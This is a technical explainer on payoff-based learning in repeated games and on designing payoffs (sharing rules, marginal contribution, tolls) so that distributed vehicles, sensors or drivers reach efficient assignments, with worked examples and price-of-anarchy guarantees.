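# Payoff-based learning for decentralised assignment: reaching efficient joint actions without observing other players

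## Assignment as a repeated game in which players see only their own payoffs

With payoff-based learning, several independent decision-makers can reach a good joint choice without observing one another. Each player picks an action, receives a payoff that depends on everyone's actions, and chooses its next action using only its own past actions and payoffs. Game theorists study these methods to find out how little a player needs to know to end up playing well. Control engineers use them to run groups of machines. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* (Shamma, 2009) gives weapon-target assignment, data routing, mobile sensor coverage and teams of autonomous vehicles as examples. Here the players are programmable components, so the designer chooses the actions, the payoffs and the learning rule.

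Payoff-based learning appeals to engineers because it doesn't require a model of the whole system. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, give the example of wind farms. Each turbine slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, and engineers lack accurate models of how the individual settings combine into total power. A central optimiser would therefore have no accurate function to optimise, but each turbine can still measure its own output.

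### Vehicles, targets and payoffs

Suppose two vehicles each choose one of two targets in each round. Target L is worth 10 and target S is worth 4, and a target's value counts once however many vehicles choose it. The designer wants to maximise the total value of the targets covered, which is the system objective. It equals 14 when the vehicles split up, 10 when both choose L and 4 when both choose S.

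To turn this into a finite strategic-form game, one lists the players 1, …, N, gives each player i a finite set of actions, and gives each player a payoff function Uᵢ. The payoff function assigns a number to every action profile a = (a₁, …, a_N), which is one action for every player, taken together. The total payoff is W(a) = U₁(a) + … + U_N(a). The system objective belongs to the designer and is not part of the game, so somebody has to decide what number each vehicle receives. One simple choice is the equal-share payoff, which divides a target's value equally among the vehicles that chose it. Vehicle 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

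| | Vehicle 2 picks L | Vehicle 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1 picks L** | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| **Vehicle 1 picks S** | 4, 10 | 2, 2 |

Here the total payoff equals the system objective in every cell. Equal sharing brings that about, and other payoffs would not. If each vehicle received the full value of its target, two vehicles on L would collect a total payoff of 20 while covering a value of 10, and a rule that maximised total payoff would send both of them there. (Many theorems also assume payoffs between 0 and 1, so a real system would divide all these numbers by a constant larger than 10.)

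### Equilibria and the paths that lead to them

A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. In the table, a vehicle alone on S earns 4 and would earn 5 by joining the other on L, so neither split is an equilibrium. Both vehicles choosing L is an equilibrium, because a vehicle that switched to S would earn 4 instead of 5. The only equilibrium therefore covers 10 out of a possible 14. If S were worth 6, the two splits would become the equilibria, both of them optimal, and the vehicles would have to settle which one goes to S.

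Some games have no pure equilibrium at all. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, give this one:

| | Column picks A | Column picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks A** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Row picks B** | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

From (A, A), the column player gains by moving to B. The row player then gains by moving to B, then the column player by going back to A, and finally the row player by going back to A, which returns them to (A, A).

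Such loops cannot occur in a potential game, which has a single function φ, the potential, whose change equals the payoff change of any player who moves alone. For the vehicles, φ is 15 with both on L, 14 at either split and 6 with both on S. When a vehicle leaves the shared L for S, its payoff drops from 5 to 4 and φ drops from 15 to 14. When it leaves the shared S for L, its payoff and φ both rise by 8. Every one-player improvement raises φ, and there are finitely many profiles, so a chain of improvements must stop, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium. The profile with the highest potential need not be the one the designer wants, and in the vehicle example it is not. Shamma makes the same point about drivers choosing roads, where the potential and the overall congestion are different functions.

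Weak acyclicity is a weaker condition than having an exact potential. It requires only that, from every profile, some sequence of one-player improvements leads to a pure equilibrium. If vehicle 2's payoffs in the earlier example are measured in a unit twice as large, 5, 4, 10 and 2 become 2.5, 2, 5 and 1. Every incentive keeps its direction and improvements still end with both vehicles on L, so the game is weakly acyclic. However, it has no exact potential. On a round trip through the four cells, starting with both vehicles on L and with vehicle 1 moving first, the movers' payoff changes are −1, −4, +8 and +0.5. These add up to 3.5, whereas the changes in any function add up to zero on a round trip. Shamma uses a looser definition, under which φ need only rise whenever the mover's payoff rises, and the rescaled game has a potential by that definition. Whether a theorem about potential games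 applies can therefore depend on which definition it assumes.

The gap widens with more than two actions. Suppose the row player in Pradelski and Young's game also has a third action, C. Against A, it pays 20 to the row player and 10 to the column player; against B, it pays 50 to each. The loop remains, so even the looser kind of potential cannot exist, because it would have to increase at every step around the loop. But the row player can now switch from (A, B) to (C, B), where neither player wants to move, and every other profile also has an improving path to (C, B). *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* characterises weakly acyclic games by a "weak potential", a function that increases along some improving sequence but not necessarily along all of them.

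*Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) describes weakly acyclic games as particularly relevant to cooperative control. *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) notes that players in these games reach an equilibrium if they best-respond with some inertia, meaning that they sometimes repeat their previous action.

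### What a player gets to see

How a player can improve depends on its information. A fully informed player knows everybody's payoff function and sees everybody's actions. It has nothing to learn: each vehicle could compute that a split is worth 14 and follow an agreed tie-break. Under an uncoupled rule, a player knows its own payoff function and sees the others' actions, but its behaviour does not depend on the others' payoffs. A payoff-based rule, which the literature also calls completely uncoupled, uses only the player's own past actions and the payoffs that came with them. Shah and Marden write it as

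pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ( aᵢ(1), Uᵢ(a(1)), …, aᵢ(t−1), Uᵢ(a(t−1)) ),

where pᵢ(t) is the list of probabilities with which player i picks each of its actions in round t, and Fᵢ is the learning rule. Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, count this among the most restrictive classes of rule as far as information goes. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, spells out how little it leaves: the player does not know how many others there are, and does not know its own payoff function beyond the values it has already received.

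When both vehicles have just gone to L, vehicle 1 under an uncoupled rule sees the other vehicle there, calculates that S would give it a payoff of 4, and stays. Under a payoff-based rule, it knows only that it chose L and received 5. If it chooses L again and receives 10, the change in payoff is its only evidence that another player exists. Several of the rules that reach optimal profiles depend on such changes, so they require an interdependent game, in which any group short of all the players can change the payoff of someone outside it.

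The formula also restricts the joint distribution in any given round to a product of individual ones, because each player draws its own action separately. If two vehicles tried to take turns on L by each going there half the time, they would both go there or both miss it in half of all rounds. Borowski and colleagues show that this restriction can reduce payoffs. In their small example game, independent play at the only Nash equilibrium earns each player about 1/3, while a coordinated distribution earns about 1/2. Their remedy is to let every player observe the same random signal.

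Some recent control papers use "payoff-based" in a second sense. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) and *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) apply it to learners that receive a vector of payoffs, one for each action, including actions they did not take. This is closer to the "oracle-based" level in Shamma's 2009 classification, which lies between observing others' actions and observing one's own payoff. At that level, a player receives an aggregate report, such as a traffic bulletin, from which it can work out the payoff each of its actions would have given. In the vehicle game, a learner that receives the vector gets (5, 4), while the payoff-based player in Shah and Marden's formula gets 5. Guarantees proved for learners that receive the vector do not carry over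 to players that observe only the payoff of the action they took.

### What no such rule can promise

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled dynamics can guarantee that every group of players reaches a Nash equilibrium and stays there. This holds even though uncoupled players see much more than payoff-based ones. In their model, each player's strategy is a set of probabilities over its actions. The strategy changes continuously, at a rate that depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function.

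One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly. Player 1 must then mix in the proportion that leaves player 3 indifferent, so in the new game's only equilibrium player 1 plays its first action with probability 0.52, for example, while the other two stay at 0.5. A rule that works in the new game must leave player 1 at rest at that point. Only player 3's payoffs differ between the games, and an uncoupled rule for player 1 cannot depend on them. So when the other two are at 0.5, player 1 also rests at 0.52 in the original game, where it should move back to 0.5.

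The same argument shows that, for any small displacement, no player's own displacement pulls it back toward the equilibrium. In the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium, every diagonal entry is zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as convergence would require.

The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that respond only to the current state. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled dynamics do converge in some families of games, including two-person zero-sum games and two-person potential games. Toonsi and Shamma add internal memory to the dynamics and find that, for any given isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes over all its actions, some such rule can reach it, at least from nearby. However, for each rule there is another game in which it fails. Randomness helps more, as in an uncoupled rule that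 Talebi describes. A player repeats its action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise picks at random. In any game with a pure equilibrium, play under this rule settles at such an equilibrium with probability 1.

A payoff-based player cannot run that rule because it does not see whether the others repeated their actions and cannot compute a best reply. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no payoff-based rule makes play converge with probability 1 to a pure equilibrium in almost every game that has one. Babichenko's discussion paper of the same title shows that no payoff-based rule with finite memory meets the weaker aim of making the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium tend to 1 in almost all these games.

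An example with a third vehicle gives a rough reason. Vehicle 2 chooses S and receives a payoff of 4 every round. It once tried L and found it crowded. Later another vehicle leaves L for a third target, so L would now give vehicle 2 more than 4, but nothing in vehicle 2's record changes. Vehicle 2 has to test L again from time to time to notice the change, and each test moves the group away from the profile it had reached. This is consistent with Babichenko's positive result that a payoff-based rule can converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. Such an equilibrium leaves room for players to keep testing occasionally.

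The theorems for payoff-based rules guarantee that play is at good profiles for a high share of the time, which Pradelski and Young explicitly distinguish from convergence. This guarantee also requires conditions on the game. According to Talebi's survey, no payoff-based rule keeps play at pure equilibria for even a share 1 − ε of the time in all games that have them, but such rules do exist for interdependent games. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, note that rules of this kind repeatedly search the entire strategy space and are very slow except in special cases.

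### Stochastic stability

Stochastic stability is used to prove claims that hold "most of the time". When all players follow a learning rule with finite memory, the group as a whole is a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The exploration rate ε governs how often players try something new. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the process spends in it does not shrink to zero as ε does. In Pradelski and Young's version, for any small tolerance there is a level of ε below which the process spends all but that fraction of rounds in the stable states. The concept is also used outside assignment. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), for example, uses it to describe the long-run outcomes of its learning agents.

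A chain with three states is enough to show how one finds the stable ones. Let X, Y and Z be three joint assignments, with these probabilities of jumping in one round (otherwise the group stays put):

| From | to X | to Y | to Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | ε³ | 0 |
| **Y** | ε⁵ | – | ε² |
| **Z** | ε⁵ | ε | – |

This is a perturbed chain. With ε = 0 the group never moves, and with any small positive ε it can reach every state from every other. A recurrence class is a set of states that the chain with ε = 0 never leaves once inside, and within which it can reach every state from every other. Here each state is a recurrence class by itself. The resistance of a jump is the power of ε in its probability, so jumps with higher resistance are rarer. X→Y has resistance 3 and Z→Y has resistance 1.

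A rooted tree has one state as its root and one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The tree's resistance is the sum of the resistances of its arrows.

- With Y as the root, the cheapest tree is X→Y and Z→Y, at 3 + 1 = 4.
- With Z as the root, the only tree is X→Y→Z, at 3 + 2 = 5.
- With X as the root, the cheapest is Z→Y→X, at 1 + 5 = 6.

Peyton Young's 1993 theorem states that the stochastically stable states are those in the recurrence classes at the root of a tree with the lowest total resistance. Here, only Y meets this condition.

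This chain is small enough to check the answer exactly. The long-run share of a state is proportional to the sum, over all trees rooted there, of the product of the jump probabilities along the tree. The shares of Y, Z and X are therefore proportional to ε⁴ + ε⁸, ε⁵, and ε⁶ + ε⁷ + ε¹⁰ respectively. At ε = 0.1 they are 90, 9 and 1 per cent; at ε = 0.01 they are 99, 0.99 and 0.01 per cent. As ε shrinks, the lowest power dominates. X is the hardest state to leave, with an exit resistance of 3 against 2 for Y and 1 for Z, so comparing exit resistances alone would wrongly select it. The chain spends almost no time in X because the routes into it are so improbable.

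Real learning rules have far more states, and moving from one recurrence class to another may take several steps. The resistance from one class to another is then the lowest total resistance of any path between them in that direction, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

Shah and Marden analyse a case with one player, who chooses between action A, which pays 0.5, and action B, which pays 0.8. The process has three classes: the player is content with A, content with B, or discontent and searching at random. A content player tries the other action with probability ε^c, where c is at least 2. After a trial, or while searching, the player settles on an action that pays u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where b is a constant between 0 and 1, and otherwise searches at random. Leaving either action has resistance c, while settling on B has resistance 0.2b and settling on A has resistance 0.5b.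 The minimum-resistance trees therefore have total resistance c + 0.2b for B, c + 0.5b for A and 2c for the searching state. The process favours B when ε is small because B is easier to enter.

The margin between A and B is only 0.3b, so the player strongly favours B only when ε is very small. With b = 1 and c = 2, the player spends about 76 per cent of its time on B at ε = 0.01 and about 98 per cent at ε = 0.000001. A content player tries something new about once in ten thousand rounds when ε = 0.01 and about once in a trillion when ε = 0.000001.

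## Choosing the payoff each player receives

With equal-share payoffs, the only equilibrium of the two-vehicle game covers a value of 10 out of a possible 14, so any learning rule that leads the vehicles to an equilibrium will lead them to that one. The designer therefore chooses the payoffs first, a step control engineers call utility design. Marden and Wierman, in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, study a planner who cannot assign players to resources and can only decide how to divide the resulting value among them. Marden and Roughgarden explain that the operator of a sensor network may be in that position because there are too many sensors, too little is known about the area, or a need for stealth restricts communication.

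Let G(a) be the system objective, as distinct from the total payoff W(a). In most of the problems below, G is a sum over resources such as targets or roads. A resource r with value vᵣ contributes vᵣ·g(k) when k players choose it. In a covering problem, a resource counts once however many players choose it, so g(k) = 1 for all k ≥ 1. If each vehicle hits its target independently with probability p, then g(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that at least one of the k vehicles hits it.

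It must be possible to compute each player's payoff from information available near that player, and a player that raises its own payoff should also raise G. Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet.

### Paying everyone the system objective

The simplest way to align the players with the designer is to set Uᵢ(a) = G(a) for every player. This makes G a potential, because when a player changes its action, its payoff changes by exactly as much as G. Every profile that maximises G is therefore an equilibrium. With both vehicles on L, each receives 10, and if one moves to S, both payoffs rise to 14, so the two splits are the only equilibria.

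This design requires someone to measure the whole objective in every round and send the result to every player. A player also learns little about its own action from that result. If ten vehicles out of a thousand try new targets in the same round, all ten see the same change in payoff, which combines the effects of their trials, and none can tell whether its own trial helped.

### Marginal contribution

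A marginal-contribution payoff is the system objective with the player present minus the objective without it:

Uᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a without i).

The subtracted term does not depend on what player i does. When i changes its action, its payoff therefore changes by exactly as much as G, so G is again a potential and every maximiser of G is an equilibrium. The vehicles now play this game:

| | Vehicle 2 picks L | Vehicle 2 picks S |
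|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle 1 picks L** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| **Vehicle 1 picks S** | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

With both vehicles on L, removing one leaves the covered value at 10, so each contributes nothing and either would gain 4 by moving to S. Any move changes a player's payoff by the same amount as it would if everyone received G, but G no longer has to be broadcast. When G is a sum over resources, the payoff is the sum of vᵣ[g(k) − g(k−1)] over the resources the player chose. Calculating it requires only the value of those resources and the number of players on each. For vehicles that hit with probability p, the bracket equals p(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹, the chance that this vehicle hits and the k − 1 others miss. At a target worth 10 with p = 0.8, a lone vehicle receives 8, and each of two vehicles receives 1.6.

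The wind farm does not split up in this way. A turbine's marginal contribution is the farm's total power minus what the farm would have produced with that turbine switched off. Nobody can measure the second amount while the turbine is running, and engineers lack a model accurate enough to calculate it. They may have to use measured output as each turbine's payoff, either the turbine's own or the whole farm's.

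David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a closely related payoff, the "wonderful life utility", for groups of learning agents. It equals G minus the value G would have if player i took a fixed default action. The default does not depend on the player's current action, so G is a potential by the same argument. If the default is to stay idle, the two payoffs are the same.

### Tolls

A toll can turn an existing payoff into a marginal contribution. Suppose each of k drivers on a road incurs a delay c(k), and a driver's payoff is minus the total delay on its route. The planner wants to minimise total congestion T(a), the sum over all roads of k·c(k). When a driver joins a road that k − 1 others already use, that road's part of T grows by

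k·c(k) − (k−1)·c(k−1) = c(k) + (k−1)[c(k) − c(k−1)].

The term c(k) is the driver's own delay. The rest is the extra delay that the driver causes the k − 1 others, which a driver has no reason to take into account. Marden and colleagues set the toll equal to that part:

t(k) = (k−1)[c(k) − c(k−1)].

A driver's delay plus toll on a road now equals the amount the driver adds to T there. Suppose one driver switches routes while the others keep theirs. Roads on both the old and new routes keep the same number of drivers, so nothing changes on them. T falls by the delay and toll the driver had on each road they leave, and rises by the delay and toll they have on each road they join. The driver's payoff therefore changes by exactly minus the change in T, so −T is an exact potential.

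The same steps work for any objective that sums h(k)·c(k) over the roads, where the planner chooses the function h. The toll becomes (h(k) − 1)c(k) − h(k−1)c(k−1), which reduces to t(k) when h(k) = k. A driver following a payoff-based rule needs to know only the sum of delay and toll, but whoever sets the toll needs to know the number of drivers on the road and how the delay depends on that number.

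Marden and colleagues tested the toll in a simulation of 1000 vehicles on the network from Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everybody slower. A vehicle can travel through an upper or a lower junction. On the upper route, the first road has a delay of k/1000, where k is the number of vehicles on that road, and the second has a delay of 1. The lower route has the same delays in reverse order. A road with no delay links the two junctions. Without tolls, it is an equilibrium for every vehicle to take the first upper road, the link and the second lower road. Each vehicle then has a delay of 2, and total congestion is 2000. If the vehicles split evenly between the upper and lower routes, each would have a delay of 1.5, and total congestion would be 1500.

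The vehicles followed simple experimentation, a payoff-based rule under which a player adopts a trial action only if it gave a higher payoff than the current one. The exploration rate was 0.25 per cent, so on average 2.5 vehicles tried a random route in each round, and the simulation ran for 10,000 rounds. Without tolls, the vehicles approached the equilibrium with a total congestion of 2000. With tolls, about 500 vehicles settled on each of the four outer roads, and total congestion was about 1500. The number on the link kept fluctuating around 500, but this did not affect total congestion, which depends only on the numbers on the other four roads because the link has no delay.

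The tolls cancel almost all of the drivers' time savings. With 500 vehicles on a road whose delay is k/1000, each pays a toll of 0.499, so the two roads of this kind collect 499 in total. Delays and tolls now add up to 1999, compared with 2000 before. Congestion fell by a quarter but the total payoff hardly changed, so maximising total payoff is a different objective from minimising congestion.

Closing the link would also have cut congestion to 1500, but someone would have had to know which link to close. The toll formula works for any network, but Marden and colleagues warn that it guarantees only that the best profiles are equilibria, and that worse equilibria may remain.

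Two vehicles are enough to produce an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose vehicle 1 can reach L, worth 10, and a target M, worth 9, while vehicle 2 can reach L and a target T, worth 1. With marginal-contribution payoffs, vehicle 1 on L and vehicle 2 on T is an equilibrium. Vehicle 1's payoff would drop from 10 to 9 if it moved to M, and vehicle 2's would drop from 1 to 0 if it joined vehicle 1 on L. This assignment covers a total value, G, of 11, whereas vehicle 1 on M and vehicle 2 on L would cover 19. The assignment is still an equilibrium if both vehicles receive G as their payoff, since G would fall from 11 to 10 if either vehicle moved alone.

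### Equal share and other sharing rules

The designer can also choose a sharing rule, which is a list of numbers f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and give each of the k players on resource r a payoff of vᵣ·f(k). Marginal contribution is the sharing rule f(k) = g(k) − g(k−1), and equal share is f(k) = g(k)/k. Every sharing rule requires the same measurements, namely the values of the player's own resources and the number of players on each.

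Every sharing rule also produces a potential game. The potential is the sum over resources of vᵣ[f(1) + … + f(kᵣ)], where kᵣ is the number of players on resource r. It is a potential because a player that joins a resource adds its own payoff there to the sum. For equal share in the first vehicle game, the potential is φ, which is highest with both vehicles on L. With marginal contribution, the bracketed sum equals g(kᵣ), so the potential is G.

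Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, prove that equal share is the only sharing rule whose payoffs always add up to the system objective. If all k players choose one resource, their payoffs add up to the objective only if k·f(k) = g(k), so f(k) must equal g(k)/k for every k. Under equal share, a learning rule that maximises total payoff therefore also maximises the system objective. However, the optimum need not be an equilibrium, as the first vehicle game shows.

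Equal share solves the game with M and T, because vehicle 2 would receive 5 for joining vehicle 1 on L, and vehicle 1 would then leave for M. Equal share and marginal contribution each solve the small game in which the other fails, so comparing them requires a measure that covers many games.

The price of anarchy is the system objective at the worst equilibrium as a share of the optimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio at the best equilibrium. For a sharing rule f, each is the lowest value over every game the designer might face, because the designer often has to fix f before knowing how many players there will be or which resources each can reach. A price of anarchy of 0.6 then means that every equilibrium in all of those games reaches at least 60 per cent of the optimum.

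### Finding the worst game by linear programming

Paccagnan and colleagues compute the exact price of anarchy over infinitely many possible games with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. They first observe that the worst game needs only two actions per player, the one the player takes at the worst equilibrium and the one it takes at the optimum. Deleting the other actions leaves both profiles and the ratio between their values unchanged.

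Three counts then describe each resource: a players use it only at the equilibrium, b players use it only at the optimum, and x players use it at both. Resources with the same counts are interchangeable, so a whole game boils down to a list of numbers θ(a, x, b), the total value of the resources of each type. The program uses three sums over the types:

- The objective at the equilibrium is the sum of g(a+x)·θ, which the program fixes at 1.
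- The objective at the optimum is the sum of g(b+x)·θ, which the program maximises.
- The sum of [a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1)]·θ must not be negative.

The last condition expresses equilibrium. If each player considered switching alone to its optimal action, then at a resource of type (a, x, b), each of the a players would give up f(a+x) and each of the b players would gain f(a+x+1). No player gains by switching from an equilibrium, so the total losses are at least as large as the total gains. The proof shows that using this single condition on the total, instead of one condition per player, still gives the exact answer. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum.

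A covering problem with two players can be solved by hand. Let f(1) = 1 and f(2) = s, with s between 0 and 1, and suppose the players are at an equilibrium that covers a value of 1.

- Suppose one player holds each covered resource and the other player should hold it (a = 1, b = 1). The condition then leaves a margin of f(1) − f(2) = 1 − s. The optimum can include that much extra value that nobody covers at the equilibrium, so it can reach 2 − s.
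- Suppose both players crowd onto each covered resource and only one of them should stay (a = 1, x = 1). The margin is f(2) = s, and the optimum can reach 1 + s.

No other type of resource gives a worse ratio, so the worst ratio is the larger of 2 − s and 1 + s. Marginal contribution has s = 0 and a price of anarchy of ½. Equal share has s = ½ and a price of anarchy of ⅔, the highest for any s. The game with M and T shows the flaw in the first bullet, and the game with L and S shows the flaw in the second.

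To find the best sharing rule, one treats the numbers f(1), …, f(n) as unknowns too, where n is the largest possible number of players. The problem stays linear because multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant does not change the equilibria. The resulting linear program has n + 1 unknowns, and its number of constraints grows with n². Its size does not depend on the number of actions.

### Guarantees for covering problems

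For covering problems there is a direct formula. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, show that if f(1) = 1, f never increases and at most k players can choose the same resource, the price of anarchy is 1/(1 + χ). Here χ is the largest of the numbers j·f(j) − f(j+1), for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k−1)·f(k). It gives these guarantees:

| Most players that can choose the same resource | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Optimised rule |
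|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

The last figure for the optimised rule is 1 − 1/e, and no polynomial-time central algorithm can guarantee more when all players have the same options, unless P = NP. For up to ten players, the optimised rule, which Ramaswamy and colleagues credit to Martin Gairing, gives a player alone at a resource its full value. When two players choose the same resource, each receives 0.418 of its value, compared with 0.5 under equal share. Each of three players receives 0.254 rather than 0.333, and each of ten receives 0.065 rather than 0.1. The payoffs at a crowded resource therefore add up to less than its value. The optimised rule does better than equal share because these lower payoffs make crowded resources less attractive.

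Researchers had usually bounded the price of anarchy with a method called smoothness, which applies only if the payoffs never add up to more than G. Paccagnan and colleagues show that for covering problems, smoothness cannot give a guarantee above ½ for any sharing rule, even the one that achieves 0.632.

A designer may not know how many players can end up on one resource. Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design*, study the case where only an upper bound is known. If the bound is 10, the rule designed for 10 guarantees 0.632, even if at most two players can ever share a resource. The designer could instead assume that at most two will share one, and choose the rest of the rule to limit the loss if more do. By the paper's formulas, this guarantees 0.667 if the assumption holds and about 0.590 if it does not. The paper also gives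 an algorithm with which the players learn the true maximum while they adjust their actions. Its worst-case guarantee is at least as good as that of the rule designed for the true maximum, although either may do better in individual games.

### Objectives beyond covering

In many problems each additional player adds something, but less than the player before. The function g is then concave, and G is called submodular. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, derive exact formulas for the price of anarchy in this case. For g(k) = √k and up to 20 players, it is about 0.63 for marginal contribution and 0.77 for equal share. They find that equal share comes close to the optimised rule for g(k) = kᵈ when d is between 0.5 and 1, and that its price of anarchy falls to ½ at d = 0, the covering problem.

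Assigning vehicles that hit their target with probability p is another submodular problem. With marginal contribution payoffs, the guarantee simplifies to 1/(1 + p), so it falls from nearly 1 for unreliable vehicles to ½ for perfect ones. For p = 0.8 and ten vehicles, Paccagnan and Marden compared the guarantees with results from 100,000 random games. Each game had 11 targets with random values between 0 and 1, and each vehicle could choose between two targets picked at random. They exhaustively searched each game for its worst equilibrium and its optimum.

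| Payoff design | Guaranteed price of anarchy | Lowest ratio in the random games |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised rule also left fewer games at or below any given ratio up to 0.95 than the other two rules did. The guarantee does not imply this, because the linear program optimises only for the worst game. The random games were milder than the worst possible ones, partly because each vehicle had only two options, each a single target.

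In a second test, 100 radio stations each stored up to five of 1000 data items, and the objective was to serve as many requests as possible from nearby stations. The optimised rule served more requests than equal share, both on average and in the worst of 100,000 random cases. In the setting examined in detail, play reached an equilibrium after between five and six passes through the stations on average, and never needed more than 11. The stations took turns choosing their best responses, so they knew the payoff of every option. Payoff-based players do not know this, so these figures do not measure how long they would take to reach an equilibrium.

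If each additional player adds more than the one before, g is convex and G is called supermodular. With g scaled so that g(1) = 1, equal share then has the best possible price of anarchy, n/g(n) for n players, but this can be very low. For g(k) = k², it is 1/n. Suppose ten players each use a private resource worth 1, and a common resource worth 1 is empty. Under equal share, a player who moves to the common resource alone still receives 1, so no player gains by switching. Together they produce 10, but they would produce 100 if they all used the common resource. Marginal contribution has an even lower price of anarchy, 1/19 for ten players, although the optimum is always one of its equilibria.

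### The trade-off between the worst and the best equilibrium

The price of stability matters for learning rules that lead to the best equilibrium. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that in covering problems a sharing rule cannot have both a price of anarchy above ½ and a price of stability of 1. Marginal contribution has a price of anarchy of ½ and a price of stability of 1. The optimised rule has 0.632 for both when there is no limit on the number of players per resource. Equal share has ½ for both, by their formulas, so in the worst case even its best equilibrium reaches only half of the optimum.

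The two vehicle games show why the conflict arises. For the optimum always to be an equilibrium, players who share a target must receive nothing. Otherwise, a vehicle could gain by abandoning a target of its own that is worth slightly less than its share of a crowded one. But if players receive nothing for sharing, vehicle 2 has no reason to join vehicle 1 on L, and vehicle 1 has no reason to leave for M.

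A designer can choose an intermediate rule. For example, a lone player could receive the full value, each of two players a third, and three or more players nothing. The formulas give this rule a price of anarchy of 0.6 and a price of stability of 0.75, which is the highest price of stability possible for a rule that guarantees 0.6. It happens to solve both vehicle games. Two vehicles on L would receive 3.33 each, so one of them moves to S for 4. In the other game, vehicle 2 leaves T to receive 3.33, and vehicle 1 then moves to M.

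Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid the trade-off by using more information. Their design compares the best resource that a player could have to itself with the best uncovered resource that the player, or any player linked to it, could choose. Two players are linked if one currently occupies a resource that the other could choose, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The player receives its marginal contribution if its own option is at least as good, and its share under the optimised rule otherwise.

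With vehicle 1 on L and vehicle 2 on T, the most valuable resource vehicle 2 can have to itself is T, worth 1, while M, worth 9, is unused and vehicle 1 can reach it. Vehicle 2 therefore receives a share of L if it moves there, and vehicle 1 then moves to M. This design always has an equilibrium, with a price of stability of 1 and the same price of anarchy as the optimised rule. Someone has to collect information about resources that a player cannot reach, but the player still needs to observe only its own payoff.

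### Payoffs computed from partial information

All these guarantees assume that whoever computes the payoff knows how many players are on the resource. A sensor at the target could count them. If each vehicle instead computes its own payoff from radio messages, it may leave some of the others out of its count. Recent work on utility design deals mainly with this problem.

*Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) extends the linear programs to any pattern of who observes whom. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) shows that in covering problems, no sharing rule can guarantee a price of anarchy above ½ if even one player cannot observe one other player. Marginal contribution still achieves ½ if at least one player in every pair observes the other. The guarantee drops quickly when several players observe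 nobody. If three out of ten vehicles observe nobody and the other seven observe everyone, the best possible price of anarchy is ¼, and marginal contribution achieves it.

For supermodular objectives, missing information does not weaken the guarantee. Singh and Brown prove that a player can ignore the others, using f(k) = 1 for every k, and still achieve the optimal n/g(n) on any network. For submodular objectives of the form kᵈ, they have only numerical examples, in which the sharing rule optimised for full information stays close to the best possible when some players become blind. Their guarantees apply to games that have a pure equilibrium, and some combinations of a network and a sharing rule produce games without one.

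A limited budget also weakens the guarantee only slightly if individual costs are small relative to it. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies payments from a fixed budget to participants who each have a cost, where additional participants bring diminishing returns. If the payments follow marginal contributions and the largest individual cost is a fraction λ of the budget, every pure equilibrium reaches at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the optimum. This bound is about 0.47 when λ is 10 per cent and approaches ½ as λ shrinks.

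In *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) ask how few messages are enough in covering problems with marginal-contribution payoffs, where each player picks one resource. They assume that the players can all choose different resources and that no player has two options of equal value. Their procedure starts from a strict equilibrium of the game with full information, in which every player would lose by moving. It then lets player i hear from player j only if j holds a resource that i could choose and that is worth more than i's own. The starting equilibrium becomes the only one, and it would stop being an equilibrium if any of these links were removed. The worst equilibrium is therefore at least as good as it was with full communication.

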